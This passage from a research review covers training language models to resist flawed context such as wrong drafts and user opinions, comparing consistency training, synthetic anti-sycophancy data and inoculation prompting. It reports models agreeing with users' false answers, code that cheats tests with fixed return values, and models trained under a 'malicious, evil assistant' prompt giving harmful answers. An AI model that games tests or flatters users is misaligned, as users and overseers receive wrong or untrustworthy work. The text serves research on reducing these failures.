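Accuracy after a wrong draft rose by 23 points on AIME24, a test with only ten problems, but stayed 11 points below the clean-context baseline. The gains on the other three tests were between 2 and 7 points. Removing the instruction to check the draft was simpler and did at least as well. With the wrong draft still in the prompt, it raised the original model's scores to 41.3% on AIME24, 46.6% on AIME25, 30.1% on HMMT24 and 42.3% on HMMT25.

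They also trained the model with GRPO on the same mathematics problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. This raised its AIME24 score from 17.5% to 22.5% when it answered after a wrong draft. The paper doesn't say whether the GRPO prompts included drafts, so the small gain may come from ordinary RLVR or from RLVR on prompts containing errors.

The last two columns show that fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points when the draft was correct. On AIME24 and AIME25, the new scores are close to those of the original model with no draft, as if the fine-tuned model had stopped using drafts, even though half its training examples had taught it to reuse correct ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have become too quick to discard useful work or spent too much effort on checking.

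### When is it worth ignoring the context?

Whether this kind of training pays depends on how often the draft is right. If a share q of drafts are right, a model's average score is

score = q × (score after a right draft) + (1 − q) × (score after a wrong draft)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 90% when given a correct draft and 30% when given a wrong one. Training it to be more sceptical changes these scores to 80% and 50%.

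| Share of drafts that are right | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 84% | 77% |

The training helps only when the share of right drafts is below G / (G + L), where G is the gain after wrong drafts and L is the loss after right ones. Here that threshold is 20 / (20 + 10), or two thirds.

By the same calculation, Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning would raise the average score only if fewer than 51% of drafts were right on AIME24, 19% on HMMT24 and HMMT25, and 7% on AIME25. Without a draft, GPT-OSS-20B solved between 40% and 59% of these problems. If its own drafts were right about that often, the training would lower its average score on three of the tests and make almost no difference on AIME24.

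In most software projects, existing code is correct far more often than wrong, so a general distrust of context could do more harm than the bugs. A model that could tell good drafts from bad ones wouldn't face this trade-off. In the invented example, suppose the model would score 60% with no draft. If it kept every correct draft and started over whenever the draft was wrong, it would average 75% when half the drafts were correct, compared with 60% before training and 65% with general distrust.

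### Training on opinions that may be right or wrong

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* describes training data that can discourage a model from simply distrusting the user. The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, regardless of whether it was true. A model that always agreed or always disagreed with the user would fail on this data.

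They also removed every claim that the model misclassified when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't classify a claim correctly on its own, training on that claim can't teach it that the truth is independent of the user's view, and may teach it to answer at random. Without this filter, the 62-billion-weight Flan-PaLM behaved erratically. With it, the model rejected almost all false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, even when the user endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, however, began to agree with every false sum. The researchers suspect that it had passed the filter mostly by guessing.

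On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the training made models 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to repeat the user's opinion. The improvement on false sums was much larger, but those sums are so obviously false that the result is little evidence of how models handle subtle mistakes. The filter also limits what models can learn from the method, because it removes the questions on which a model most needs to decide how much to trust the user.

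### Training a model to match its answer to a clean prompt

Consistency training uses the model's own clean-context answers as its target. In the sales example, a developer would first ask for the annual total without offering a guess, and the model would answer 120. The developer would then add "I think it's 110" to the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the same answer as before. In its simplest form, the training minimises

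loss = −log P(y | flawed prompt)

where y is the model's answer to the clean prompt. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, but the clean answer needs to be good. If the model gets the clean question wrong, consistency training will teach it to be wrong more reliably.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the method. Training on one kind of misleading prompt also reduced the effect of eight other kinds, which suggests that the models hadn't just memorised how to handle one form of words.

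*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three other kinds of training. One matched the model's activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. Another used DPO, with the answer to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and the answer to the flawed prompt as the rejected one. The last used ordinary fine-tuning on good answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each trained model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested, and its accuracy on the same exam with no suggestion.

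| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoided the user's error | Gemma 3 27B, no suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided the user's error | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Matching answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Matching activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

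Matching answers helped both models and reduced their ordinary accuracy little or not at all. Gemini had less room to improve and gained only 3 points. Fine-tuning Gemini on the older model's answers lowered its ordinary accuracy by 24 points, which suggests that training on examples worse than the model's own work is a risky way to reduce quality-matching. DPO made Gemini more likely to adopt the user's error, although it greatly helped the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Irpan and colleagues ran all the Gemini tests with its reasoning turned off.

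In Irpan and colleagues' training data, the user's preferred answer was always wrong, so a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, as with Nam and colleagues' planted errors. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much, but they tested only questions with a wrong suggestion or none. A user's correct suggestion is useful evidence, and training a model to answer as if it weren't there teaches the model not to use it.

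Consistency training also needs a clean version of each flawed prompt. Developers can easily delete a user's guess, but they can't delete insecure code that an agent has to build on. They could instead pair each flawed project with a corrected copy, as Sun and colleagues did in their C and C++ experiment, and train the agent to write the same code in both. This would teach it not to copy flaws, provided that the same new code could work in both versions.

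Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested the method on something closer to author inference. Their prompts contained up to 32 harmless facts about a person, which can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B on 200 prompts with facts about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions. The targets for the Hitler prompts were the model's own answers without those facts. After training, the model no longer took on the identity of any of 44 real and fictional figures, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. In this case, a small amount of training weakened the link between the context and the character the model adopts. Nobody seems to have tried the same training with contexts that suggest a careless programmer.

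The effect of training can depend heavily on what the model is trained to match. Gautam and colleagues also had users reject every reply for up to 20 turns, after which Gemma without this training often produced text that resembled distress. Training it to match answers almost eliminated such text, but training it to match activations made the problem worse, as did two related methods that matched other internal quantities.

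### Asking for the flaw during training

Sometimes developers have to train on flawed examples because they have no better ones. A model fine-tuned on code that cheats its tests would normally learn to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that the model cheats less after training if the training prompts ask for cheating.

In their coding experiment, every training solution passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning a fixed value, so it failed on other inputs. The researchers added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to each training prompt and left it out after training. Models trained this way wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than models trained on the same code without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, Qwen2 7B performed better than before training, even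 though every solution it trained on was a cheat. Unrelated instructions were much less effective.

Author inference suggests why this might work. The training data would otherwise suggest that the assistant is a programmer who cheats, but with the instruction it fits a good programmer who does as asked, so the model's default should change less. The quality tags that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining work in a similar way.

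The exact wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. In another experiment, a small model was trained on conversations in which the user's solution to a mathematics problem was always correct, and it learned to approve wrong solutions too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions most likely to produce the flaw before training usually worked best, so developers can screen out weak ones in advance.

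This method protects a model's behaviour in clean contexts but may not protect it in flawed ones. It may also teach the model to produce the flaw when something in the context triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They later gave harmful answers to unrelated questions under several other system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), including a benign one. Insecure code in a user's project might have a similar effect.

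Adding consistency training afterwards can help. Gautam and colleagues took three models that had learned from harmful examples in this way, put the training instruction back into the prompt, and trained the models to answer as they did without it. Harmful answers fell to nearly zero under that instruction and became rarer under reworded and indirect versions. The test used only eight questions, with five answers each. The training also started from a known instruction, whereas a developer protecting a coding agent has to guess which flaws its users' projects will contain.
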